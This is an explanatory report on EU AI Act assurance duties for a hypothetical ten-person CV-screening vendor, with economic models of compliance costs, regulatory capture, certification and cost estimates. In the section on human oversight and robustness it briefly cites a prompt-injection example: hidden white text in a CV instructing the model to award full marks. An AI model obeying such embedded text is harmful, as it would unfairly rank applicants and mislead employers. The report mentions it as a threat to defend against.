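# Can small AI vendors meet safety assurance requirements without locking in incumbents?

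## What small AI vendors must prove, and to whom

Safety assurance is evidence, checkable by outsiders, that a system is safe and does what its maker claims. For an AI product, this usually means test results, documentation of how the system works, records of the maker's procedures, outside audits, and reports of problems since the sale. Legislatures and large buyers increasingly ask AI vendors for such evidence. The most detailed demands come from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

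Much of this work costs about the same regardless of the vendor's size or sales. A test plan for hiring software, for example, is no shorter for a vendor with fewer customers. Economists call this a fixed compliance cost, and it is why people have long worried that safety rules also shelter incumbents, the established and usually large firms, from competition.

A hypothetical company of ten people sells a tool for screening CVs. An employer uploads a few hundred applications, and the tool scores each one against the job description and returns a ranked shortlist. The company licenses the tool's language model from a large supplier instead of training its own, and adds its own instructions, scoring rules and interface.

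### Why a CV screener counts as high-risk

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current wording. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, which covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

A listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and does one of four modest jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, polishing work a human has already finished, detecting odd patterns in past decisions, or preparing for a human assessment. The company almost certainly can't claim this exemption by arguing that a shortlist is only preparation, because any listed system that profiles people stays high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin stressed in its advice to businesses. Under EU data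 protection law, profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's performance at work, and scoring job candidates is hard to describe as anything else. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout might qualify for the exemption, but its vendor would still have to document why before selling it and enter it in an EU database.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was required to give vendors guidelines on these borderline cases by 2 February 2026. It published a draft in the spring and took comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

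The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Here the provider is the ten-person company, not the supplier of the model. The employer, which uses the system in its work, is the deployer. A company based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

### What the company must produce

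Risk management comes first and continues for the life of the product. The company must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both normal use and predictable misuse, and adopt measures against them. This duty covers only risks that better design or better information could reasonably reduce. The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the product before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance.

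The obvious risk in hiring software is discrimination, so the rules on data apply. A provider that trains a model must show that its training, validation and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as it can make them. If development involves no training, those rules cover only the test data. The company will want to rely on this lighter requirement, but it may not be entitled to, because someone did train the underlying model.

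Even on the lighter reading, the company needs a good test set. To find out whether its tool shortlists applicants of one ethnic origin less often than others, it has to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The amended Act lets a provider process such data to detect bias, but only where no other data would do. The provider must also use safeguards such as pseudonyms and access controls, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Ten people can do this specialised work, but a start-up is unlikely to have done it before.

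To allow human oversight, the company must design the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, interpret a score, overrule it and stop the system. The company must also help recruiters stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The instructions for use must state how accurate the tool is, by what measure, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The tool must also withstand attacks. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV instructing the model to award full marks.

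All of this goes into the technical documentation, which an authority or assessor can inspect. Annex IV of the Act sets out nine headings, which cover the system's purpose and design choices (including the use of other firms' pre-trained models), signed and dated test reports, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale, among other things. The company must finish the file before the first sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years.

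Besides the file, the company needs a quality management system, which is its written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its product. Article 17 lists thirteen things the procedures must cover, including a strategy for complying with the Act, design controls, a testing schedule, data management, record-keeping and a statement of which staff are responsible for what. In a firm of ten, two or three people would fill nearly all the roles. The system may be proportionate to the firm's size, and small firms have some simplified options, but the rigour and level of protection must stay the same. It is not obvious from the wording how much relief that leaves in practice.

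After selling the tool, the company must collect data on how it performs in customers' hands and check that it still meets the requirements. The Commission must give vendors guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The company must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. It must then investigate the cause and correct it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the company could have to report a shortlist that turned out to have excluded older applicants unlawfully.

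Non-compliance can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For SMEs, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. EU law defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 staff that also stay under set limits on turnover or assets.

### What the company needs from its supplier

Several of these duties concern a component that the company did not build and cannot inspect. The Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it documentation covering such things as the model's intended tasks, architecture and data, though the supplier may protect its trade secrets. The company and its supplier must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company will get, which must be enough for it to comply in full. The Commission may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

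That right is strong in law, but a ten-person firm may find it hard to use against one of the largest technology companies in the world, and it can turn down only so many suppliers. The standard documentation also would not show how the model treats the CV of a 58-year-old accountant, so the small firm has to find that out itself.

Its position is weaker still if it builds on a finished product, such as a general-purpose chatbot, instead of a bare model. A firm that turns such a product into a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original maker must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a line in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

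### Who checks the evidence

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. The Act has two versions of this assessment for the uses listed in Annex III.

In the first, the provider does the assessment alone. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. No outsider has to review the file beforehand, but an authority can demand it afterwards. Anyone can read the database entry, which includes the declaration and the instructions for use.

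The second version involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to do outside assessments. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical file. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If all other methods fail, it can ask for access to the model itself. It issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for listed uses, carries out periodic audits, and has to assess any change that might affect compliance. This process is much more demanding, and it makes the vendor's market entry depend on a third party's schedule.

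Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently need the second version. Providers of these systems could assess themselves if they had fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical specifications that create a legal presumption of compliance. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. For recruitment tools and the other listed uses, self-assessment is the rule whether or not standards exist.

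So the ten-person company does not have to hire an auditor. But because the standards are missing, it must work out its own method of meeting each requirement and describe that method in detail in the file, a job a larger firm would give to its legal department. The Commission can also end the exemption from outside assessment by extending notified-body assessment to the other listed uses, after weighing how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

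A product needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. If the supplier retires the model and offers a successor, the company would have to rerun its tests even though it did not choose the change. If the new model behaves differently enough, the company would have to assess the whole tool again.

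The vendor must satisfy its customers as well as the authorities. The employer has its own legal duties, including providing competent human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months and telling workers and their representatives when it uses such a system on them. It needs the vendor's paperwork to meet most of these duties. Buyers also set requirements that are not in any AI law, such as security questionnaires and the formal security authorisation that some governments demand. Laws aimed at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models, do not apply to the ten-person company.

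### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in standards and in national governments' preparations, and commits the EU to easing it without lowering the level of protection. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further Commission guidance still to come at that point, including on risk management and quality management.

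The new dates come with a transitional rule that matters for competition. A high-risk system already on the market before the start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A CV screener on sale in November 2027 can therefore still be sold to private employers without any of the file described above until its maker significantly redesigns it. A rival launched in January 2028 needs the whole file from the first day. Software changes often, so this advantage for earlier entrants may not last long.

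### Two meanings of lock-in

People who warn that AI rules will "lock in" incumbents can mean either of two things. One is that the duties act as an entry barrier, a cost that keeps some new firms from starting. The other is that customers stay with their current vendor because of switching costs, which are what they would lose by moving to another.

Assurance duties can create barriers to entry and also make it harder for customers to switch vendors. An employer that has trained its recruiters on one vendor's instructions, set up its logs and informed its works council will have to repeat much of that to change vendors. The ten-person company is also a customer, and has to retest the tool and rewrite the file to switch to a cheaper model supplier. A shorter form for small firms lowers the entry barrier but doesn't help an employer switch vendors. Documentation in a common format would help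 that employer, but might not save a new vendor any time.

### Three tests

Whether small firms can afford the duties depends on the size of the bill relative to their revenue and on whose time the work takes. Three months of work by the only engineer who understands the scoring rules may hurt a firm more than an invoice for the same amount.

Even if small firms can afford the duties, they may not enter the market and grow, because another business may look easier. The AI Act will provide some evidence, since the Commission must report how many firms enter the market once the Act applies and how many of those are SMEs. The first report is due by 2 August 2028, only eight months after the rules for recruitment tools begin. A count of entrants will also miss firms that never started, and it will not show whether the entrants have grown. Growth matters because lighter duties stop at some size.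 Partly to soften that step, the 2026 amendments extended several of them to small mid-caps, which are firms that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff and stay under set financial limits.

The third test is whether safety is preserved, meaning that the evidence vendors must still produce would let an outsider discover a biased hiring tool. Exempting every small firm would easily pass the first two tests, but a biased tool harms the applicants it rejects whatever the size of its vendor. This test is the hardest of the three to measure, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun and nobody can compare hiring tools that met them with hiring tools that did not.

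## What economic theory predicts about compliance costs and competition

Economists have two main accounts of how safety duties affect small firms. In the first, compliance costs are harder on small firms because large firms can spread them over more sales. In the second, buyers often can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so they choose a familiar vendor. The ten-person company with the CV-screening tool has both problems. Theory alone can't determine which matters more, but it does show what the answer depends on.

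### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost every vendor of a hiring tool €250,000 a year. If the ten-person company sells €1 million a year, it spends 25% of its revenue on compliance. A rival with sales of €100 million spends 0.25%. The small company can't recover the difference by charging more, because employers would then buy from the rival.

A textbook model shows how many firms a market can support when each must pay such a cost. In the model, n identical firms sell the same kind of tool. If they sell Q units in total, the price is a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody would buy and b is how far the price drops with each extra unit. Each firm pays c to serve one more customer and a fixed F a year to operate.

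Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Its most profitable choice is to sell (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, and the price then exceeds c by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost:

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

New firms enter as long as this is larger than F. Entry stops when the two are equal, and solving for n gives:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

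The market supports that number of firms, rounded down. The quantity (a − c)²/b measures market size. If it is €100 million, customers would gain €50 million a year in total from a tool that firms sold at cost.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms the market supports | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250,000 | 19 | €250,000 | 0 |
| €500,000 | 13 | €510,000 | €10,000 |
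| €5 million | 3 | €6.25 million | €1.25 million |
| €5.25 million | 3 | €6.25 million | €1 million |

The same €250,000 duty removes six firms from the market with low entry costs and none from the one with high entry costs. The effect depends on the size of the duty relative to firms' existing fixed costs.

Most markets for AI applications are cheap to enter. The ten-person company could start small because it licensed a model instead of training one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. A further €250,000 in compliance costs would barely change how many firms can afford that. Frontier developers may face larger compliance bills, but these would have to reach tens of millions before they changed the number of firms much.

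In the model, the number of firms falls from 19 to 13, but customers' total gain from the tool drops only from about €45 million a year to €43 million, because 13 firms still compete hard. In the three-firm market, customers lose nothing, since the same three firms charge the same price and absorb the €750,000 compliance cost between them. The duty would therefore need to prevent nearly €2 million of harm a year to be worth having in the 19-firm market, but only €750,000 in the three-firm market.

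Small niches are a bigger worry, because a duty that only reduces the number of firms in a large market can turn a small one into a monopoly. A market one twenty-fifth the size, perhaps for tools that screen nurses' CVs in a single language, supports three firms at a fixed cost of €250,000 but only one at €500,000.

This crude model treats all firms as identical, so it can't show which ones leave, though those with the fewest sales are the most likely to. It also leaves out any benefits of the duty to buyers.

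### When an incumbent gains from a higher bill

The table also shows when a firm might want a costlier rule. In the three-firm market, a €250,000 duty reduces each firm's profit by that amount and drives nobody out, so all three should oppose it. If the duty costs €1.3 million, the market has room for only two firms, and each earns about €4.8 million after fixed costs, nearly four times what it earned before. A firm that expects to be one of the two should welcome the rule, even though it pays the full cost.

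Hviid and Olczak (2015) proved a general version of this in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. A firm that can raise everybody's fixed cost just enough to exclude one rival will profit, provided that each additional competitor reduces profits by less than the one before. Most standard models of competition among a few firms meet that condition. The strategy can be profitable even if the firm's own costs rise by more than its rivals', and even if it is less efficient than the firm it excludes. Their examples include compliance costs and vexatious lawsuits. The result assumes that the firm can raise the cost and that rivals believe it will stay in the market afterwards.

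By the same calculation, the 13 survivors in the crowded market get only about €10,000 each. So where a duty drives out the most small firms, the remaining firms gain little from it, as long as they are all alike.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can reduce competition from a fringe of small firms. With predatory pricing, the dominant firm loses money by selling cheaply until its rivals give up, in the hope of profits later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they cut their output at once, and it can immediately raise its price or take their customers, even if none of them closes.

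Raising rivals' costs may not cost the dominant firm much. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator". A large seller of HR software that already has a testing team and a legal department is in roughly that position.

The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its existing sales by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. That depends heavily on what customers would do instead. If employers would go back to reading CVs by hand as soon as the price went up, the dominant firm would gain nothing by raising its rivals' costs.

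Salop and Scheffman also allowed for a case in which customers benefit. Higher costs normally raise prices and leave customers worse off, but if the dominant firm's action makes people want the product more, customers can be better off despite the higher price. A safety standard that gave employers good reason to trust hiring software might have this effect.

### Why an industry might ask for rules

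These models explain why a firm might want a costly rule, but not how it would get one. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People now call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Stigler's article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

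According to Stigler, an industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts new firms until each firm's share is small. The US aviation regulator of the time had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

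He explained the politics by who pays attention. A rule that costs each voter a few dollars and earns an industry millions will have energetic supporters and hardly any opponents. A politician who refuses ten such industries gives all ten a reason to fund a challenger.

Stigler tested parts of his theory. Consistent with it, states in the early 1930s set looser limits on truck weights where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways relied on long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for. His evidence on occupational licensing was much weaker. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

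One reason to be careful about applying Stigler's theory to AI assurance is that the AI Act doesn't cap the number of vendors, whereas the airline regulator in effect capped the number of airlines. Anyone who completes the required documentation can sell a CV screener, so the most an incumbent can get from the Act is a higher cost of entry for its rivals.

Stigler also thought that small firms do better in politics than in the market, because politicians consider the number of firms as well as their sales. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil consumption, and the largest got 3.8%. By the same logic, one would expect a legislature to add lighter duties for SMEs.

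The larger gap in Stigler's theory is in explaining how regulation begins. Industries fight new rules too often for the theory to account for it, according to ProMarket (2021), an online economics magazine. A critique in ProMarket also faulted him for treating a regulator as either wholly subservient to business or wholly free of it. Demand for a rule can come both from public-spirited people and from firms that hope to hurt a competitor, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes.

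### Direct and indirect effects

A rule affects a firm directly through the money the firm has to spend, and indirectly by changing its competitive position when the rule burdens some rivals more than others. Firms that complain about a rule are usually describing the direct effect. Bartel and Thomas (1985) separated the two effects and tried to measure them in *Predation through Regulation* (published as a journal article in 1987).

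They identified two sources of indirect effects. A compliance asymmetry arises when some firms pay more per unit of output to comply, even though the rules are enforced equally. An enforcement asymmetry arises when inspectors enforce the rules more strictly against some kinds of firm. Both occurred in US workplace-safety and environmental regulation in the 1970s. Small firms paid more per unit of output, and safety inspectors visited them more often per worker, though that inspection bias had mostly disappeared by 1978.

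Bartel and Thomas then compared pay and profits across US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. When they ignored differences between firms, regulation seemed to lower profits and had a weak positive effect on pay. When they allowed for plant size, union membership and region, pay rose with regulation in industries with large, unionised plants in the North and Midwest, and fell in industries with small, non-union plants in the South and West. They concluded that the first group was gaining wealth at the second group's expense.

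Their profit figures support a weaker claim about plant size alone. With union membership and region held at their averages, regulation reduced profits at every plant size they evaluated. Larger plants lost less than the smallest ones, but the advantage of size stopped growing at about 200 workers. They considered their profit data poor and trusted the pay results more. They also had to use fines as a stand-in for the cost of workplace-safety rules, and they didn't weigh the rules' overall benefits against their costs.

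In one of their examples, American environmental rules were stricter for new plants than for old ones. The AI Act's transitional rule similarly favours tools already on sale when its duties begin. In the 19-firm market, if existing vendors kept their fixed cost of €250,000 and newcomers faced €500,000, no newcomer could break even until seven of the 19 had left.

### When buyers cannot see quality

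All of this treats assurance only as a cost. But employers buying a CV screener can see its price and interface, not whether it marks down older applicants. They may not find out even after using it for a year, because they never meet the people it rejected.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly such a market can go wrong. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars sell at one price.

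If that price is 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer. No buyer will pay 1 for that. If the price falls to 0.8, owners of cars worth more than 0.8 withdraw them, and the average drops to 0.4, worth 0.6 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

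When customers can't distinguish an AI vendor's bias tests from a competitor's unsupported claims, economic theory predicts that the careful vendor suffers most. It has paid for the tests but can't charge more as a result. Without some way to prove its quality, it may leave the market or stop testing.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Most of them favour firms that are already large. A brand works because customers can punish the firm by not coming back, so it does little for a company with no customers yet. An employer that is nervous about hiring software and has no other evidence of its quality will buy from a company it has heard of. Akerlof also warned that these institutions can concentrate power.

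A credible certificate can help an unknown firm more than a famous one, because the famous firm's customers already trust it. The best evidence comes from eBay, which awards badges to sellers who meet its standards. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found that eBay's "top rated seller" badge helped sellers most when they had short track records, when their markets were crowded, and when few others in their category had the badge.

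Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, studied what happened when eBay made certification more selective. Entry by new sellers increased most in the markets where qualifying had become hardest, and the average quality of new sellers rose there too. This is probably because a stricter standard leaves more good sellers without a badge, so buyers think better of sellers who lack one, including all newcomers.

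The evidence is mixed. *Designing Quality Certificates* examined a redesign in which eBay dropped most customer reports from its certificate criteria and relied more on administrative data. Sales then seemed to become more concentrated among large sellers, so what a certificate measures may affect competition as much as whether the certificate exists.

### Minimum standards and certificates

An eBay seller can trade without a badge, but the CE mark is mandatory for any new high-risk AI system sold in the EU, such as a CV screener. Economists call this kind of requirement a minimum quality standard, and the case for it is less clear-cut than the case for an optional badge.

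Leland modelled minimum quality standards in a 1979 article, using licensing as the main example. He found that quality tends to fall in any market where only sellers know the quality of what they sell, and that a minimum standard can make society better off in some of these markets. He also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. This is relevant to the AI Act because AI companies sit on the committees that write its harmonised standards.

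According to a summary of the article on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification lets buyers choose an uncertified product. This works less well for hiring tools, because the employer chooses the tool and the applicant bears the harm.

Metzger re-examined the question in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed that "lemons" problems are general. But he found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable in a market with these problems, so a legislator who has shown that buyers can't see quality still has to show that the proposed standard would help.

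A mark that every lawful vendor carries can't distinguish the ten-person company from other lawful vendors. It can only reassure buyers that the worst products are off the market, and only if bad vendors find it hard to get. The CE mark on a CV screener rests on the vendor's own assessment. If a careless vendor can write a plausible file as cheaply as a careful one, both will pay for the paperwork and buyers will learn nothing from the mark. The threat of an inspection or a fine makes the mark informative because it falls mainly on vendors whose files are false.

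Even an informative certificate might not raise small vendors' profits. Qian and colleagues modelled one supplier of a foundation model and two competing firms that build products on it. Policies that sharpened competition on quality always helped consumers. They also raised the supplier's profits but cut those of both application firms, which had to spend more to keep up with each other. The analysis fixes the number of application firms at two, so it can't show whether either would leave the market. It suggests that the ten-person company and its supplier could have opposite interests in rules that make quality easier to compare.

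### Stopping at the visible floor

A certificate also gives firms a reason to aim for whatever it measures. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), a summary of research on eBay's redesign, describes sellers who learned the badge's cutoff and adjusted their effort to stay just above it.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) model the same behaviour among AI vendors in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. The vendor chooses how open its product is to outside checking and how much it does to reduce harm. The customer buys only if the openness reaches a fixed minimum, which could be set by a purchasing questionnaire or a legal documentation duty, and then decides how closely to monitor the product. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only with usable evidence, which is more likely when the product is open and the customer has been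 monitoring it.

The vendor always stops at the minimum level of openness, because more openness would bring no extra sales, cost money and make a penalty more likely. It decides separately how much to do about harm, based on how likely it is to get caught.

Switching costs make detection less likely. A customer gathers evidence to claim compensation or to threaten to leave. A customer who can't easily leave has less use for evidence and gathers less of it, so the vendor faces less risk and spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

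In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. With high lock-in, the vendor does a little, and the probability falls to 0.37. If customers can move their data and settings to another vendor more easily, it falls to 0.27. Adding independent audits as well reduces it to zero.

Audits account for most of the reduction in harm in that last step. The proofs behind the example show that audits less than half as strong would also bring harm to zero, however locked in the customer was. This holds only if the auditors are really independent. Burnat and Davidson accept that auditors can share the vendor's interest in merely looking rigorous, and audits by such auditors would add little.

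Paperwork can also reduce harm in the model. With the same numbers and a customer who doesn't monitor, doubling the required openness would cut the probability of harm from about 0.42 to 0.27, the same level that easier switching reaches. But it would also quadruple the vendor's spending on openness, which would be a heavier burden for a small firm.

The model's main limit is that it has one vendor and no entry, so it can't show whether audits would drive small firms out. Its numbers are also illustrative, not estimated from data. But the model does include a minimum value that a sale must have for the vendor to sell at all. The figures imply a minimum of about 0.12 with high lock-in and 0.20 once audits have brought harm to zero. The vendor needs roughly 60% more from its sales because it now has to make the product safe.

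That increase doesn't include the price of the audit, because the vendor in the model gets it for free. A bias test or a redesign also costs about the same regardless of how many customers a firm has. So the assurance that works best in this model could still be a barrier to entry.

Liability for actual harm also makes the vendor safer in the model, even when evidence from monitoring is scarce, but its expected cost rises with the harm instead of being the same for every firm. The EU has moved only partway towards such liability. It withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in October 2025, and its revised product liability law covers software but still requires a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two.

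### What each theory would lead one to observe

If compliance affects competition mainly through its fixed costs, the number of new firms should fall most in markets that were cheap to enter, especially small niches, and barely change among frontier developers. Careful and careless vendors should leave in similar proportions because both pay the same cost.

Stigler's theory and the raising-rivals'-costs models predict that large firms will support costly duties and exemptions for existing products, and resist anything that makes the duties cheaper for others to meet, such as free templates or shared test data. They also predict that incumbents will oppose duties that cost them money without excluding anyone. Resistance to cheaper compliance is the most useful sign to look for in lobbying records, because a large firm that supports a safety rule may simply want the product to be safe.

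If buyers' ignorance is the main problem, theory predicts that credible assurance will bring unknown vendors more sales and that some small vendors will pay for certificates before any law requires them. It also predicts that the firms that leave after a rule takes effect will have had worse products than those that stay.

If Burnat and Davidson are right, vendors' documents should be much alike, all at about the required level, while their products differ. The customers who would find it hardest to switch are likely to monitor least and suffer the most harm. Outside testers are likely to get worse results than vendors report, and the gap should be smaller where regulators or researchers have independent access.

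A fall in the number of small vendors would be consistent with several of these theories. Telling them apart would require knowing how well the products of the firms that left the market worked, but firms that close are the least likely to leave test results behind.

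## Estimates of what EU AI Act compliance costs a small provider

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act. A team from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote it for the European Commission, which was still drafting the law. Most later estimates, including the alarming ones, reuse its numbers.

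The study was finished in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act, so it estimates the cost of five requirements from a 2020 policy paper rather than the duties now in the law. Those requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

### Hours times wages

Governments use the Standard Cost Model to measure red tape. An analyst breaks a duty into activities, gives each one a number of minutes, and multiplies the time by an hourly wage. Renda and colleagues took the minutes from tables the German government uses, where the time depends on the difficulty of the task. They set the wage at €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

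The calculation was for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, a figure taken from prices that a few software and marketing firms had published online.

| Requirement | Hours | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 | 0 | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37.2 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 | 0 | €3,627 |
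| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total | 343.0 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The extra €18,300 pays for a fifth of a full-time employee's time, some outside security testing and a €500 purchase. The total is about 17% of the system's development cost.

Firms that the team consulted said the €32 wage was too low for AI specialists. The team kept it because those firms came from the EU's richer countries. At €64, the annual cost would be about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

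Some of the other amounts look low for hiring software. The study's summary lists the €500 as the budget for buying data, and the ten-person company is unlikely to find a representative set of CVs for its bias tests at that price.

The 17% figure also can't show whether the Act favours large firms. The team made compliance costs proportional to investment so that it could scale them up to the whole economy. A system that cost €340,000 counts as two units and is assigned twice the compliance cost of one unit. Because this method excludes fixed compliance costs, it gives a start-up and a multinational the same 17% rate.

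### Work that firms would do anyway

Estimates of compliance costs subtract the cost of work that a sensible vendor would do without the law, such as checking that its product is accurate. Analysts call this work "business as usual".

Renda and colleagues had no data on what vendors were already doing, so they used an index of how heavily each sector relies on data, reasoning that firms already handling a lot of data are better prepared. They assumed that IT, the best-prepared sector, would avoid half the cost, and scaled the other sectors down from there, so that transport firms would avoid less than 6%. They also assumed that most sectors would gradually catch up with IT. These assumptions reduced the estimated average cost per system in 2025 by 36%, to €18,629.

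Since the ten-person company is a software firm, the same reasoning would halve its bill to about €14,600. But a sector's use of data doesn't reliably show whether a particular firm tests for bias, and a start-up gets the same discount as a software company with a compliance department.

The team also assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. This affects its estimate of the total cost to the EU economy in 2025, €347–726 million, but not the estimate for the company, because the company's tool is high-risk.

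### The cost of a quality management system

The study's other main estimate, for the quality management system, relies largely on one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at the medical technology company Philips. In two interviews he described a firm with 100 employees bringing one medical device to the EU market. The team showed his figures to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents judged them the most realistic.

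| Item, for a firm of 100 | No system yet | System already in place | Paid to an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 | No |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 | No |
| Audit the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 | Yes |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 | No |
| Audit the information security system | €32,550 | €32,550 | Yes |
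| Document the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 | No |
| Document the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 | No |
| Review of the product file | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 | Yes |
| **One-off total** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** | |
| Annual audit | €9,000 | €9,000 | Yes |
| Employee to run the system | €62,400 | €62,400 | No |
| **Annual total** | **€71,400** | **€71,400** | |

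The headings here correct an error in the study's own table, which swaps them and puts the higher figures under "Company using QMS". Anyone who copies that table without reading the surrounding text will wrongly conclude that firms with a quality system pay more than firms without one.

The table also includes €62,400 a year for the employee in the costs of both kinds of firm. But according to the text, a firm that already had a quality system would be spending this money anyway, so its annual cost should be €9,000.

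The information security system covers how the firm protects its data. The team included it because they expected such systems to become best practice, as they had for medical devices. They thought firms that handle no personal data might pay less, but that would not apply to a company that processes CVs.

### The bill for ten people

To adapt these figures to smaller firms, Renda and colleagues split each cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff:

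total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

They treated the annual audit and the employee as entirely fixed, and staff training as entirely variable. They split everything else in half.

Without a quality system, a firm of 100 pays €167,100–235,625 in fixed costs and €97,300–165,825 in variable costs in the first year, or about €2,600–4,000 per employee. A firm of ten pays the same fixed costs and a tenth of the variable costs, about €177,000–252,000 in total, or €17,700–25,200 per employee.

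But the ten-person company can assess its own tool, so it has no notified body to pay. Without the four lines for outside assessors, the first-year bill falls to about €130,000–185,000:

| Item, for a firm of ten | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Set up the quality system | €44,055–88,055 |
| Train staff | €160 |
| Set up an information security system | €16,500 |
| Document the quality system | €1,760 |
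| Document the product | €5,500–16,500 |
| Employee to run the system | €62,400 |
| **Total** | **€130,375–185,375** |

The employee accounts for between a third and a half of this total. The study assumes that a firm building its first quality system must hire someone full-time to maintain it, or outsource the job. That is plausible for a medical device maker with 100 staff, but a company of ten with a single product would have one of its eleven people working only on the quality system after the hire. If the job took a quarter of someone's time, the total would fall to about €84,000–139,000.

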